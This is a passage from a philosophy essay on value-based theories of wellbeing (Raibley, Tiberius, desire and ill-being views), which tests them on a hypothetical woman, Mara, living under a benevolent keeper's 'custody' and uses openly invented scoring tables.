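The total therefore fits her theory better. The phrase about environment is still useful because a person deciding what to do needs to know which lives are open to them. Telling Mara to run for a council that no longer exists would be bad advice. But the best life she can now choose may be much worse than the one she had before.

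In her interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, Tiberius says that appropriate values are ones we can fulfil in our circumstances. The University of Kansas similarly reports Raibley's view that people need values that make sense given their resources, background and cultural environment. Nobody in custody can govern the town, so self-government might stop being an appropriate value there, and Mara's failure to achieve it would then no longer count against her wellbeing.

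Her 2014 definition of the theory is less strict. It requires that a person's values can all be realised together, and only the keeper, not any of Mara's other values, prevents her from governing the town. But custody would harm her even under the stricter condition. Self-government is achievable in a free town, so achieving it adds to her wellbeing there, whereas in custody it adds nothing. Her life in custody would then lack a good it used to contain, though it would not also contain a continuing failure.

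Tiberius wants people who try to help others to ask whether the person's situation could change, as well as whether their values could. The keeper can change the terms of custody, although nobody inside can. In *Books & Papers*, a list of her work with summaries, Tiberius describes an argument she made with Daniel Haybron that policies for wellbeing should promote what the intended beneficiaries see as good for them, specifically their values and not mere preferences. A keeper that followed that advice would have to treat Mara's wish for a say in the town as a reason to give her one.

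### Evidence from a nine-day diary

Psychologists have tested whether people feel better when they act on their values. In *Value fulfillment and well-being*, Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023) examined which comes first, acting on one's values or feeling better. They asked 184 people in Europe, India and Türkiye, with an average age of 27, to complete a short questionnaire each evening for nine days, which produced 1,434 observations. Participants rated how far they felt they had acted on five kinds of value that day: self-direction (roughly, independent thought and choice), stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity. They also rated their mood, life satisfaction, motivation and sleep, which the researchers combined into a measure of positive wellbeing, and their stress, anxiety and depression, which formed a negative measure. The main analysis compared each day's answers with the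 next day's.

The relationship seemed to run in both directions. People who had acted on self-direction values reported higher positive wellbeing the following day (coefficient 0.11). The coefficients for hedonism and conformity were about half as large. Acting on hedonism values also predicted less stress, anxiety and depression. People who felt well acted more on achievement and stimulation values the next day. The abstract also says that feeling well predicted more self-direction and that feeling bad predicted less achievement, but neither result was near the researchers' own significance threshold of .01 (the p-values were .087 and .268). An earlier diary study by Grégoire and colleagues, which Hanel and colleagues discuss, had found an effect of feeling well on acting on values, but found no effect in the other direction.

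Like the nursing-home experiments, the result for self-direction suggests that people would feel worse in managed custody. But the effect is small, and the participants were mostly young people recruited through social media. If Tiberius is right, fulfilling a value should benefit people only if they hold it. The researchers expected acting on a value to matter more to people who considered it important, but found no reliable sign of this, which weakens the study's support for her view. The study may have been too small to detect the pattern, and it measured feelings, which Tiberius considers only part of wellbeing.

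Neither a much larger study nor further studies of nursing homes could settle what wellbeing is. If people who fulfil their values feel better afterwards, a hedonist can say that fulfilling values produces wellbeing, and Tiberius can say that people tend to feel good when their lives are going well by their own standards. If people felt good without fulfilling their values, or fulfilled them without feeling good, the data still could not show whether wellbeing was the feeling or the fulfilment.

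The questionnaire also measured whether people felt they had acted on their values, which is different from whether they had fulfilled them. After one of the keeper's faked elections, Mara might give herself ten out of ten for having a say in the town, but she would be mistaken. If the keeper instead repaired the streets as she had always wanted, without consulting her, she might give herself zero because she had done nothing. That score would be correct about what she did, but it wouldn't show whether getting the streets she wanted had benefited her.

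## Wellbeing as effective agency

On the values-based theory that Raibley sets out and then revises, Mara doesn't benefit directly when the keeper repairs the streets as she wanted, because she did nothing to bring the repairs about. A person benefits when they knowingly realise something they currently value, and the agency condition requires that their own activity helped to realise it. Better streets may still help Mara indirectly, for instance by making it easier to push her father's wheelchair to the park.

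### Adding up successes and failures

The theory measures a stretch of life by adding up the person's successes and failures. A success counts in proportion to how important the value is to the person at the time, and a failure counts against them in the same proportion:

W ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

W is how well that stretch of life goes for the person. Each w is the importance of one value, and the s in front of it is +1 if the person realised the value and −1 if they failed. The sum is approximate because many supporters of this approach also count pain and anxiety as bad in themselves.

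Suppose that having a say in the town has an importance of 6 for Mara, and music has an importance of 5. In a free town she wins a campaign for a bus stop and plays a good concert, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11. In custody the concert goes just as well, but the keeper ignores her campaign, so the total is 5 − 6 = −1. Custody can score much lower on this theory than on hedonism because the theory subtracts something for Mara's failure even if she has got over her disappointment by the time the concert starts.

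She also has to know that she succeeded. If the keeper adopted one of her suggestions and never told her, she would have helped improve the town without benefiting directly.

A person's most important value doesn't always determine how well her life goes overall. Raibley imagines a dissident who values democratic reform above everything else and wins it through a protest, knowing that the state will execute her for it. The success benefits her, but she would probably have realised more of her values over a normal lifetime if she had stayed at home. By the same reasoning, a woman in custody who cares most about self-government could still have a good life overall if her family, friendships and music went well for fifty years.

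Counting the successes is harder than the formula makes it look. If Mara attends ten useful meetings and then gets her bus stop, it isn't clear whether she has succeeded once or eleven times, or whether a year without a vote is one failure or 365. Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* describes a similar problem for some versions of hedonism, which count the same good twice when episodes overlap. The sum is best used to show which things matter and whether they raise or lower wellbeing.

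Raibley's theory resembles those of T. M. Scanlon and Simon Keller, who connect wellbeing with success in one's aims. But in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) treats aims as only one kind of value. For example, people can value a brother and look after the relationship, even though a brother isn't something they can achieve. Scanlon also holds that success benefits a person more when the aim is worthwhile. Raibley and Keller don't require this.

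The difference could matter a good deal in custody. A man might spend ten years building a matchstick model of the old parliament. For Raibley, finishing it benefits him in proportion to how much he cares about it, but for Scanlon it also matters whether the project was worth doing. If projects are worthwhile partly because somebody needs the results, many successes would be less valuable in custody, where the keeper already meets everyone's needs. Custody might therefore be worse for people on Scanlon's view than on Raibley's, even if they achieve everything they set out to do.

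### The man who wanted the rainforest saved

Raibley uses a rainforest example to answer the objection that his theory makes every desire self-interested. A man in the United States wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop. He learns that it has stopped, but he gets no indirect benefit such as cleaner air. It would be odd to say that his life has gone better for him, and odder still to call his concern for the forest self-interested.

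Raibley replies that the theory doesn't imply that the man benefits. The man never did anything for the forest, so saving it isn't one of the values that guide his life, and he played no part in the outcome. If he had raised money for charities that helped to stop the clear-cutting, he would have benefited to the extent that he cared about the forest. That wouldn't make him selfish, because he could have done it for the forest's sake. He needn't have saved the forest alone, as long as he made some causal contribution.

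It follows that someone who is handed a good has not realised a value. Mara values comfort, and the keeper heats her house and fills her fridge. When she was a nurse she paid for these things herself, but now they add nothing directly to her total. They still spare her cold and hunger and make it easier to play music. Even so, the agency condition is much easier to believe about nursing than about comfort. A nurse whose patients recover without her has lost what she cared about, but a person who values comfort seems to have what she wanted if her house is warm, whoever pays for the heating.

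How much a person has to do also matters. If any causal contribution is enough, Mara realises a value whenever she asks the keeper for something and gets it, and even choosing dinner from a menu counts. Raibley mentions a possible change to the theory that would avoid this by making the benefit depend on how much of their activity the person devotes to the value, or on how much they contribute to the result. Ordering dinner would then count for very little, and cooking it would count for rather more.

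The same change would reduce what many people lose when they lose political power. One voter among fifty million has almost no effect on an election's result, so voting would have added little to their wellbeing. Mara has more to lose, because her town is small and a few dozen people at a meeting can move a bus stop.

People who never took part in public life lose nothing directly when they lose public power, because it takes away nothing they were doing. A man who approves of democracy and complains about the council, but has never voted or gone to a meeting, is in the same position as the man who wanted the rainforest saved. The keeper may still harm him indirectly, for example by closing the workshop where he repairs motorcycles, and he would have no way to oppose that.

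The theory may imply that the most complete loss of power is the least harmful, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it against custody. Raibley suggests that the man may have done nothing for the forest because he believed there was nothing he could do. But if a value has to guide what a person does, a keeper who left Mara no way to act on her wish for a say in the town might stop it from being one of her values.

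The best way to avoid this is to treat valuing as partly a disposition to act. Mara served her town for years, still thinks about what she would change, and would return to the council if it reopened. The man in Raibley's example has no such history, and nothing suggests that he would act if he could. Raibley describes values as attitudes that shape a person's emotions and deliberations, which leaves room for this distinction. On this reading, Mara still has the value, and custody frustrates it.

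### Claudia, the successful and unhappy lawyer

The weighted sum also has trouble with people who succeed at what they value but are miserable. Raibley's example, taken from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, is Claudia, a lawyer who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She has made a lot of money and her peers envy her, but the work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, which she would find worthwhile, but no amount of happiness would persuade her to accept an average income. She has all the relevant facts and doesn't regret her choice.

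If wellbeing is the weighted sum, Claudia seems to be doing rather well. Raibley finds this hard to accept. He insists only that she isn't doing especially well, not that she is doing badly overall.

Raibley wants to explain why her misery should matter in a theory about values, not simply subtract more for it. His explanation starts with how values make it possible to act as a rational agent. They incorporate a lot of information, people can consult them when making plans, and they usually fit a person's emotions well enough to sustain years of effort. Succeeding by one's values is then usually a good sign of wellbeing because it is a central part of functioning well as an agent.

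But it isn't the only part, and it is a less reliable sign when a value conflicts with the rest of the person. Raibley quotes the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's remark that "there is no second-order magic". People can go wrong in reflecting on their desires, just as they can in having them, so endorsing a desire doesn't guarantee that satisfying it will do them good.

### The model of a flourishing agent

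Raibley therefore replaces the sum with agential flourishing, measured by comparing people with a model of robustly functioning agency. Realising one's values is still central to that model, but small desires count a little too. Someone who sees apples at a market, fancies one and buys it has acted successfully, even though apples aren't among their values.

The model agent is also stably disposed to realise their values, so they would still succeed in most situations likely to arise. According to Raibley, this requires backup strategies, abilities and resources, and most of what people ordinarily mean by physical and mental health. A person also needs to be in reasonably good spirits, since it is hard to pursue anything for long without them. These conditions make up the disposition, so Raibley counts them as good in themselves as well as useful.

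On this account, the keeper's help counts towards wellbeing in a way that it did not under the weighted sum. If the keeper cures the arthritis in Mara's hands, she benefits directly, although she did nothing to bring it about, because she is now better able to play music and nurse her father. But if she can keep doing these things only while the keeper remains willing, her disposition to succeed may be less stable than it looks.

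A hedonist could object that dispositions don't matter in themselves, since a person who narrowly escaped a terrible life didn't have a terrible life. Raibley replies that people rarely know which of several likely situations will come about, so they have good reason to care about more than the one that actually occurs. That is a good reason to want security in advance, but it is less clear that a danger that never materialised made a life go worse.

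Like Tiberius, Raibley wants a person to have values that can be realised together. He argues that the same success contributes less to wellbeing when the values conflict. An atomist, who thinks a life's value is just the total value of its parts, would answer that conflict is bad only when it leads to fewer successes. Raibley reports that the philosopher Antti Kauppinen goes further and holds that achievements are worth more when later ones build on earlier ones.

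Mara's nursing had this shape, since what she learned on the wards one year made her better at the job the next. Suppose one of her neighbours takes up pottery in March, chess in April and sailing in May, and does well at all three. If Kauppinen is right, the neighbour's successes add up to less than Mara's did, even if there are just as many. Custody might encourage people to live like this because nothing depends on what they learn. But in open custody the neighbour is free to stick with pottery for twenty years and become very good at it.

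Values should also respond to evidence. Raibley discusses Lynn, an invented character from the work of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, is frightened by her desires and avoids acting on them. This may make her feel safe but never brings her joy, and she doesn't reconsider when she sees that many gay people live happily. If she has no religious reason for her view and mainly fears what her family will think, her values have stopped responding to what she could learn about herself and the world. A value that a keeper implanted might fail the same test, unless the keeper also arranged the experiences that seemed to support it.

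Claudia partly fails this test too, because her misery doesn't lead her to reconsider her career. Raibley admits that this isn't enough to explain what is wrong. She would still come close to the model if she responded to every change in the market, managed her moods skilfully and was very likely to go on succeeding. He therefore adds that the model agent has little conflict between their values, drives and emotions. Claudia's values keep her in a job that her emotions are badly suited to, and this conflict is directly bad for her.

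Raibley has a reason for including this feature that doesn't depend on Claudia's case, which is that drives and emotions also help people to act. Hunger makes people eat, and enjoyment keeps them practising. The model agent also has a robust array of values and realises them, so avoiding conflict by caring about very little isn't enough to flourish.

### Anger, illness and what the model leaves open

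Flourishing agents don't have to be cheerful all the time. Raibley thinks that grief and anger can be directly good for people when something they value is under threat, because these emotions usually lead them to do something about it. In a free town, Mara's anger about a cancelled bus might prompt her to start a petition, but in custody she would have no way to act on it.

Raibley says that a very unlucky person, who fails again and again, is eventually better off being less sad than the situation would ordinarily warrant. Mara could well be such a person when it comes to the town. The theory therefore gives her a reason to become calmer, and perhaps even to take a drug that helped, as long as it didn't change her values or her other emotions. Becoming calmer would improve one part of her agency but not give her any say in the town.

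It is less clear how much the improvement would count. The weighted sum at least has a place for weights, but the model has several features and no rule for trading one off against another. The keeper would end Claudia's legal career, and with it her main way of getting the wealth and status she values, but it would also end the stress of the job. Raibley's theory doesn't settle whether she would be better off overall. For Mara, too, better health counts in favour of custody and lost public power counts against it, but the theory doesn't settle exactly how much better health would make up for the lost power.

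People who don't care whether they resemble the model raise another worry. Raibley rejects objective lists partly because he thinks that what is good for a person must be something they could find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. A man with no interest in inner harmony could object to agential flourishing on the same grounds. Raibley answers that even if wellbeing as a whole must appeal to people in this way, its ingredients needn't each appeal to someone who has never thought carefully about wellbeing. That seems reasonable, but a defender of an objective list could say much the same about knowledge or self-government.

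### What Raibley and Tiberius now hold

Raibley and Tiberius now defend a theory together in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter in *The Oxford handbook of normative ethics*, edited by Copp, Rosati and Rulli (2026). According to an April 2026 announcement of the chapter by the University of Kansas, where Raibley teaches, the most essential building block of wellbeing is having personal values and then realising them through one's own agency. "Most essential" allows for other goods, including some that people receive without doing anything.

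This brings Tiberius closer to the agency condition than her earlier definition did, which left open how much people must do themselves. Her work with DeYoung had already moved in this direction. In a 2022 paper, which Tiberius summarises in *Books & Papers*, they describe wellbeing as the "effective pursuit" of values that don't conflict and that suit the person's emotions, motives and thinking. They don't list goods that everyone needs, because each person may have their own.

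Raibley has also moved towards Tiberius, or at least the joint theory puts his concern about inner conflict near its centre. The theory counts wholehearted prizing as good in itself, and this prizing requires a person's motives, judgements and emotional responses to be aligned. Realising values over time also takes a network of traits and skills, and good relationships with other people.

Raibley illustrates the theory with three ways of spending money: at a casino, on a status symbol, or on a holiday with one's family. He says that all three could be equally good for a person if hedonism or a preference theory were true, but that they are not, even by existing measures of wellbeing. A hedonist can easily reply that the holiday probably brings more pleasure in the long run. The example works better as an illustration of the joint theory than as an argument against its rivals.

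The announcement also lists activities that psychologists have found rewarding in themselves: spending time on family relationships, gardening, sport, art, creative work, learning, playing an instrument and volunteering. Raibley says that a life with enough time for such things is about as good as anyone can hope for. Mara could do nearly all of them in open custody, though volunteering would be harder. Raibley was talking about lives in today's world, so he wasn't endorsing custody. His list still shows how much of a good life a keeper could leave intact, but it doesn't include what Mara used to do at council meetings.

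### Busy strivers and receptive lives

A theory built around agency can seem to favour people who are always achieving something, ranking a restless entrepreneur above someone who spends her evenings listening to music, watching birds and enjoying the company of people who love her. If that were right, the harsh verdict on custody might reflect little more than a prejudice in favour of being busy.

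The first half of this objection is fairly easy to answer, because Raibley's theory gives no special credit for being busy. In the weighted sum, a success counts according to how much the person cares about it, not how hard they worked for it. The entrepreneur also has Claudia's problem if his work makes him miserable. Raibley told the University of Kansas that people who pursue status may gain money and relationships but have no time to spend the money or see the people.

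On Raibley's account, a receptive life can realise values, because simply taking part in an enjoyed activity, such as fishing, dancing or contemplating poetry, counts as realising a value. Thinking counts too, since a person pondering a philosophical theory is doing something even if they hardly move. Someone who listens closely to a string quartet because she values music is realising that value, although she didn't write the piece and isn't playing it.

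Mara's father is a harder case. Suppose he spends most of the day in bed, dozes through the radio and wants nothing more than to have his family nearby. He can still take part in his relationships by asking about the children or teasing Mara about her cooking. But being loved isn't something he does, and on the model, his frailty directly lowers his wellbeing. Raibley allows that people with physical impairments can have lives that go quite well on balance. Even so, it seems wrong to judge a contented man of ninety by how closely he resembles a vigorous, middle-aged agent, and the objection still has some force here.

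Raibley also considers a much stranger receptive life, that of a woman who lives in a concrete bunker and values only the pleasure of electrical stimulation. She presses a button whenever she wants more, and tubes feed her from tanks that will last for many years. She seems to succeed at the only thing she values. Raibley doubts that she could keep this up, because without other people and a complex, changing environment she might lose the ability to think about who she is or wants to be, and would then have no values left to realise.

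That is a psychological prediction and might be wrong about a particular person. It is still a reason to worry about the most monotonous forms of managed custody, but not about custody in general, because a keeper could provide plenty of company and variety.

Counting receptive activities also weakens the case against custody. If attentive listening realises a value, so does savouring a meal or walking through a well-kept garden, and a keeper can offer plenty of all three. The agency condition then excludes much less of what the keeper provides than it first seemed to. It still excludes the repaired streets, and it still implies that Mara has lost her say in the town. She can do what music lovers do by listening to a quartet, but listening to the keeper announce a new bus route, however attentively, gives her no part in deciding it.

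## The same life scored by each theory

The figures below are invented to make the disagreement about Mara easier to see. Each of her five values has a weight for how much it matters to her, and the weights add up to 100. Her score is the weighted sum of her successes and failures, but success at each value can now range from −1 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success).

| Value | Weight | Success in the free town | Points | Success in custody | Points |
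|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 30 | 0.7 | 21 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Nursing | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | −0.8 | −20 |
| A say in the town | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | −1 | −20 |
| Music | 15 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Comfort | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 66 | | 6 |

The custody scores in the table are for open custody soon after it begins, when Mara still cares about everything she cared about before. Whether she would do better to stop caring is a separate question. She has more time for her children and her band than she did when she worked shifts. Nursing gets −0.8 rather than −1 because she still looks after her father at home. The council in the free town often ignored her, so she never had much of a say there, but under the keeper she has none at all.

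Suppose that her average pleasure also rises, from 6 out of 10 to 9. A hedonist counts only pleasure, so on that view custody has made her life 50% better. On a theory that counts fulfilled values, her score falls from 66 to 6. The agency condition also removes the 10 points for comfort, since the keeper supplies all of it, and leaves her at −4. Her score in the free town stays at 66, because she paid for her own heating there. A desire theorist scoring the same five concerns would get about 6, since a warm house satisfies her desire for one whoever pays for it. Raibley's model of flourishing agency has no weights, so it gives no total.

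Leaving pleasure out of the table may seem unfair, so we can add enjoyment as a sixth value, with a success of 0.6 in the free town and 0.9 in custody. If its weight is 20, Mara's scores become 78 and 24, and the gap between them shrinks only from 60 to 54. Closing the gap would take a weight of 200, twice the combined weight of her family, her work and all her other values. For someone who cared that much about enjoyment, hedonism and the value-based theories would roughly agree.

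### Values that need power

Mara gains a total of 10 points from family, music and comfort. She loses 40 points on nursing and 30 for no longer having a say in the town. Nursing and having a say depend more on whoever holds power than the other three do.

Comfort, safety and much of physical health need only a supplier. Music, friendship, prayer and gardening need the keeper only to leave people alone and perhaps provide a room or some seeds. Nursing, teaching, rescue work and earning a living for one's family depend on other people needing help. A very capable keeper makes that need scarce by doing the work better and sooner, without having to forbid anyone from doing it. Governing the town and protecting a neighbour from an unjust rule require power itself. Skill, free time and equipment don't help Mara do either if nobody has to act on what she decides.

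Some values need several of these things at once. Mara can love her children and play with them as long as the keeper doesn't interfere. Choosing their school requires authority, which she keeps under open custody but loses under managed custody. If she most values protecting them, she can still protect them from traffic, but not from the keeper.

The keeper is therefore best at supplying the goods that count least under the agency condition, and it takes away what people need to fulfil values that require their actions to make a difference. A hedonist cares about these facts only for their effect on how people feel, which explains most of the difference between the two verdicts.

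The agency condition adds only a little to that distance. Mara's score falls by 70 points with it and by 60 without it, so someone who finds it absurd to give her no credit for a warm house can drop the condition and still accept most of the harsh verdict. The condition is also less absurd than it looks, because as Raibley states the theory, only benefits depend on a person's own activity. Failing to realise a value is bad for a person whoever is to blame. If the heating broke down and Mara got cold, her comfort would score below zero, and the keeper's repair would benefit her a good deal by raising that score to zero, though no higher.

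### A resident who loses nothing

Piet plays the double bass in Mara's band. He values only his family, his music and his comfort, each as much as Mara does, and in the free town he worked in a warehouse for the money. He succeeds at each as well as she does, so he scores 21 + 9 + 6 = 36 in the free town and 24 + 12 + 10 = 46 in custody. If the agency condition applies, his comfort stops counting in custody, so he scores 36 there too and is as well off as before.

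On this theory, therefore, the same custody is a disaster for Mara but harmless, or even an improvement, for Piet. Anyone who claims that custody is bad on value-based theories must also say what the people in custody value.

Piet's 36 in the free town looks low beside Mara's 66, since both of them get about two-thirds of what they care about. One could score each person by that share instead. Going from the free town to custody would then take Mara from 66 percent to 6 percent, and Piet from 65 percent to 84 percent. The philosopher Eric Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues against scoring desires this way. Someone whose only desire was for Jell-O, and who got it, would have a perfect score, higher than that of a person with many fulfilled desires and a few unfulfilled ones. The objection seems right about the Jell-O, but it seems weaker against Piet, whose values aren't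 trivial. If totals are the better measure, caring about more things gives Mara more to gain in a free town and more to lose in custody. Piet scores higher than she does in custody on either measure.

### Open, menu and managed custody

Stricter grades of custody affect values that open custody does not. Suppose the menu leaves out home nursing, so Mara's success at it drops to −1. Suppose also that the fixed choice of homes and instruments reduces her success at family and music to 0.6 each. In managed custody, where she sees her children and plays when the keeper has arranged it, suppose both fall to 0.2. Piet's success at family and music changes the same way. The keeper maintains everyone's comfort at 1, and to keep the comparison simple, suppose the keeper also maintains their pleasure at 9.

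| | Pleasure | Mara | Mara, with agency condition | Piet | Piet, with agency condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free town | 6 | 66 | 66 | 36 | 36 |
| Open custody | 9 | 6 | −4 | 46 | 36 |
| Menu custody | 9 | −8 | −18 | 37 | 27 |
| Managed custody | 9 | −26 | −36 | 19 | 9 |

Most of the drop in Mara's score comes between the free town and open custody, when she loses her work and her vote. Piet is indifferent to politics, so the same move does not harm him. But his indifference protects him only as long as the keeper leaves his private life alone. Going from menu to managed custody lowers both scores by 18 points, since he and Mara care equally about family and music, and by then Piet's score is well below where it started.

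### Failing at something and merely going without it

Piet has no say in the town either, but he loses no points for it because he doesn't value having one. Mara still does, so her lack of a say is a frustration, and the weighted sum subtracts points for frustration. If failures counted as zero, she would score 24 + 12 + 10 = 46 in open custody instead of 6. So 40 of the 60 points she loses come from subtracting for frustration, and the other 20 come from goods that have gone out of her life, less the small gains elsewhere. Should failures count as negative rather than zero?

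Until recently, philosophers paid this question little attention. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, Shelly Kagan pointed out that writers on wellbeing had mostly assumed, wrongly, that an account of what is bad for people would follow easily from an account of what is good for them. In some cases, missing a good differs from suffering a bad. Mathison imagines setting out to buy an ice cream and being stopped by excruciating back pain. The pain is a separate misfortune from missing the ice cream, and no amount of missed ice cream would add up to it.

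Mathison compares three accounts of unfulfilled desires. According to the privation view, an unfulfilled desire merely adds nothing to wellbeing. This has odd results for his invented character Ryan, who can't finish his novel, whose partner leaves him and whose body hurts all the time. Ryan's wellbeing would be zero, and a tenth failure would leave him no worse off than the ninth.

On the frustration view, every frustrated desire makes a life worse, which is why Mara gets −20 for her lost say. This fits the case of Hannah, who has always wanted children and learns that she can't conceive. She seems to have suffered a harm beyond missing the joys of motherhood. But the view is too harsh about less important desires. Somebody drinking cheap wine isn't worse off for wanting a better bottle. Mathison also imagines Susan, a scientist who would love to win a Nobel Prize but won't mind if she doesn't.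 If the frustration view were right, Susan's friends should be horrified by her ambition and urge her to drop it, since she will almost certainly fail. By the same logic, a friend who foresaw custody should have warned the young Mara never to take an interest in the town.

Mathison prefers the aversion view, which holds that a person can want something without being averse to its absence, and the reverse. On this view, it is good to get what one wants and bad to get what one is averse to. For example, a bodyguard who dreads any harm to his client may feel only relief, not delight, at the end of a safe day.

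Pallies (2025) makes the same distinction in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* with three violinists playing at a party. The first is a beginner who would be thrilled to have the guests' attention but doesn't expect it. The second is a star who takes attention for granted and hates the thought of being ignored. The third only wants to be paid. All three are so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone listened. If the guests did listen, that was very good for the beginner but made little difference to the star. Being ignored was very bad for the star but made little difference to the beginner.

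How much custody harms Mara then depends on which violinist she resembles, and she may resemble different ones for different values. Suppose she loved nursing but doesn't mind being unnecessary now that her old patients are well, while she is appalled to have no say in the town. Nursing then scores 0 in custody and the town still scores −20, so her total is 26, or 16 with the agency condition. A citizen who had always taken her vote for granted would be like the star, because the vote would have added little to her life while she had it, but losing it could take a lot away.

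The wish to nurse might also be conditional. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, whose view Mathison discusses, argue that people want most things only on certain conditions, as someone might want a beer tonight provided that he still feels like one by then. If the condition fails, they say, the desire is cancelled, which means it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Many nurses would be glad if nobody needed them. If Mara wished to care for the sick only as long as there were sick people to care for, the keeper has cancelled most of that wish, and again she should score about 0 for nursing. Mathison replies that such conditions can't rescue the frustration view in general, because people do fail to get things they want while all the conditions hold. Mara, for example, has no say in the town. She may have wanted one on the condition that the town existed and had decisions to make, and both are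 still true.

Kagan's objection to the aversion view is that a person could want and dread the same feature of something, so that getting it would be both good and bad for her. Mathison considers this ordinary ambivalence. Someone may be put off an affair by the same thing that makes it exciting, and if she goes ahead, she will be better off in one way and worse off in another. A councillor with the casting vote might likewise both want and dread her responsibility.

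There is no settled view. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) argues that the frustration view is more plausible than Kagan and others have thought. According to *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, something can be bad for a person only if it connects suitably with her negative attitudes, which favours something like the aversion view. *Ill-Being for Subjectivists* is more permissive, arguing that a theory based on people's attitudes can explain bad things differently from good ones, or even do without the idea that some things are bad in themselves for people.

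The choice matters if a keeper can alter feelings. Pallies thinks that an attitude makes something bad for a person only if it disposes her to take displeasure in it. His view differs from hedonism because it counts the star as worse off for being ignored even if she never learns of it. If a drug removed Mara's every disposition to feel bad about lacking self-government but left her convinced that it mattered, her score for the town would rise from −20 to 0 on his account of what harms people. On the frustration view, she would still be failing at something she values, so her score would stay the same.

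### Whether the life is still worth living

A total of −4 seems to imply that Mara would be better off dead. Mathison argues that any complete theory of wellbeing needs goods, bads and a neutral point between them, because some lives are so bad that the people living them would be better off without them. If zero in Mara's table is the neutral point, her life in custody falls just below it when the agency condition applies and stays just above it otherwise.

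It would be a mistake to take this sum seriously as a judgement about Mara's life, because it gives a point of frustration the same weight as a point of fulfilment, and nobody has shown that it should. Woodard (2022), in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, considers whether equal amounts of good and bad contribute equally to how well a life goes, and finds the question hard to assess. Mathison argues that pain of a given intensity is worse than pleasure of the same intensity is good. Mara's fulfilled values come to 46 points, or 36 with the agency condition, and her frustrated values come to 40. Her total is therefore negative if a point of frustration counts for more than 1.15 points of fulfilment, or more than 0.9 with the condition, and nobody knows the relative weight well enough to say whether it does.

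The five values also leave out health, good spirits and the small desires that Raibley counts, and a comfortable life could satisfy dozens of those desires every week. Including any of these would raise Mara's score above −4.

The comparison with the free town is much more robust. Even if frustration counts for nothing, Mara scores 66 in the free town and at most 46 in custody. These theories can therefore support the claim that custody is much worse for her than the life she had, without supporting the claim that it is worse than no life.

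On an objective list theory, custody is even less likely to push her below zero. Rice, in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, argues that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects don't directly reduce wellbeing, though they may have bad effects or block goods such as knowledge and achievement. Mathison similarly concludes that having some autonomy is good for a person and having none contributes zero. He considers the Epsilons, the contented underclass of *Brave New World*, and the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who is happy in a town where other people secretly control nearly everything. He thinks both kinds of life are lacking in important ways but still worth living.

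He admits that such examples can't settle the matter. The Epsilons' happiness might outweigh something bad about their lack of autonomy. In examples of misery, such as addiction, the suffering could account for everything bad. He suggests that part of the horror people feel at indoctrination and manipulation is a response to a wrong, and that they mistake this response for a judgement about how the victim is faring. People could easily make the same mistake about custody.

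Some people have risked death rather than live without political freedom. Like Raibley's executed dissident, they could be giving up a life that would have been good for them because something else mattered to them more, so their choice does not show that an unfree life is worse than none.

Raibley also describes a dissident who faces prison instead of execution. She is 29, wealthy, and so committed to reform that she would stop caring about almost everything if she failed to protest. He allows that protesting might then give her the best life she could have, even with prison. It would still be a sacrifice, because she would lose goods like health and company.

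Someone like her is the hardest case for the frustration view. If a say in the town has a weight of 60 and Mara's other weights are scaled down to total 40, the score in open custody is −47, even with the comfort included. For the score to reach zero, a point of frustration would have to count for less than about a third of a point of fulfilment. If the two count equally, the view implies that a woman with a loving family, good music and a warm house has a life that isn't worth living, because she can't take part in politics. That may be true of a few people, but it seems more likely that the view exaggerates how much one failure can spoil a life.

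### The person who values nothing

Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, argues that some severely depressed people value nothing and are still badly off. If frustrated values were the only thing bad for a person, this would be impossible. He quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who was depressed when his first novel came out to good reviews. Solomon had dreamed of this all his life, but he felt nothing. Later even lunch seemed too much effort, because he would have to put the food on a plate, cut it up and chew it.

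Tully distinguishes losing the motivation to do things from losing the pleasure in them. Some depressed people lose only the motivation. They still enjoy an outing once they are on it, and it isn't clear that they have stopped wanting to go. Others lose both, and as they stop enjoying each thing, they expect less from it and pursue it less, until they no longer want it. Tully's most extreme examples come from Viktor Frankl, who described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks, ignored the call to meals and no longer responded to threats or blows. They seem to have had no desires left to frustrate. A simple desire theory has implications for them that Tully rightly calls absurd: their lives were not going badly, being beaten made them no worse off, and liberation would not have been good for them, because they had stopped wanting it.

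The same difficulty affects Mara's score. Someone who values nothing gets 0 on the weighted sum, while Mara, with the agency condition, gets −4. If the sum were all there was to wellbeing, a keeper could improve her life by making her stop valuing anything. Nobody should believe this, so the sum is wrong or at least incomplete.

One way out is to say that suffering is bad in itself, whether or not it frustrates any desire. Tully objects that wellbeing and its opposite should have opposite sources, because otherwise the same person could be doing very well and very badly overall at once. This objection isn't strong, since we can weigh suffering against fulfilled desires to get a single overall result. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if only fulfilled desires are good, nothing can directly benefit a person who has no desires, however much suffering her carers spare her.

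Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only in depression without any feelings at all, and is therefore much less serious. A person in despair still has experiences that a desire theory can count against her. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, denies that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If he is right, someone who can't get out of bed may still want very much to see her friends, and her depression frustrates that desire. This sounds true of many depressed people, but it is harder to believe of Frankl's prisoners, who showed no sign of wanting anything.

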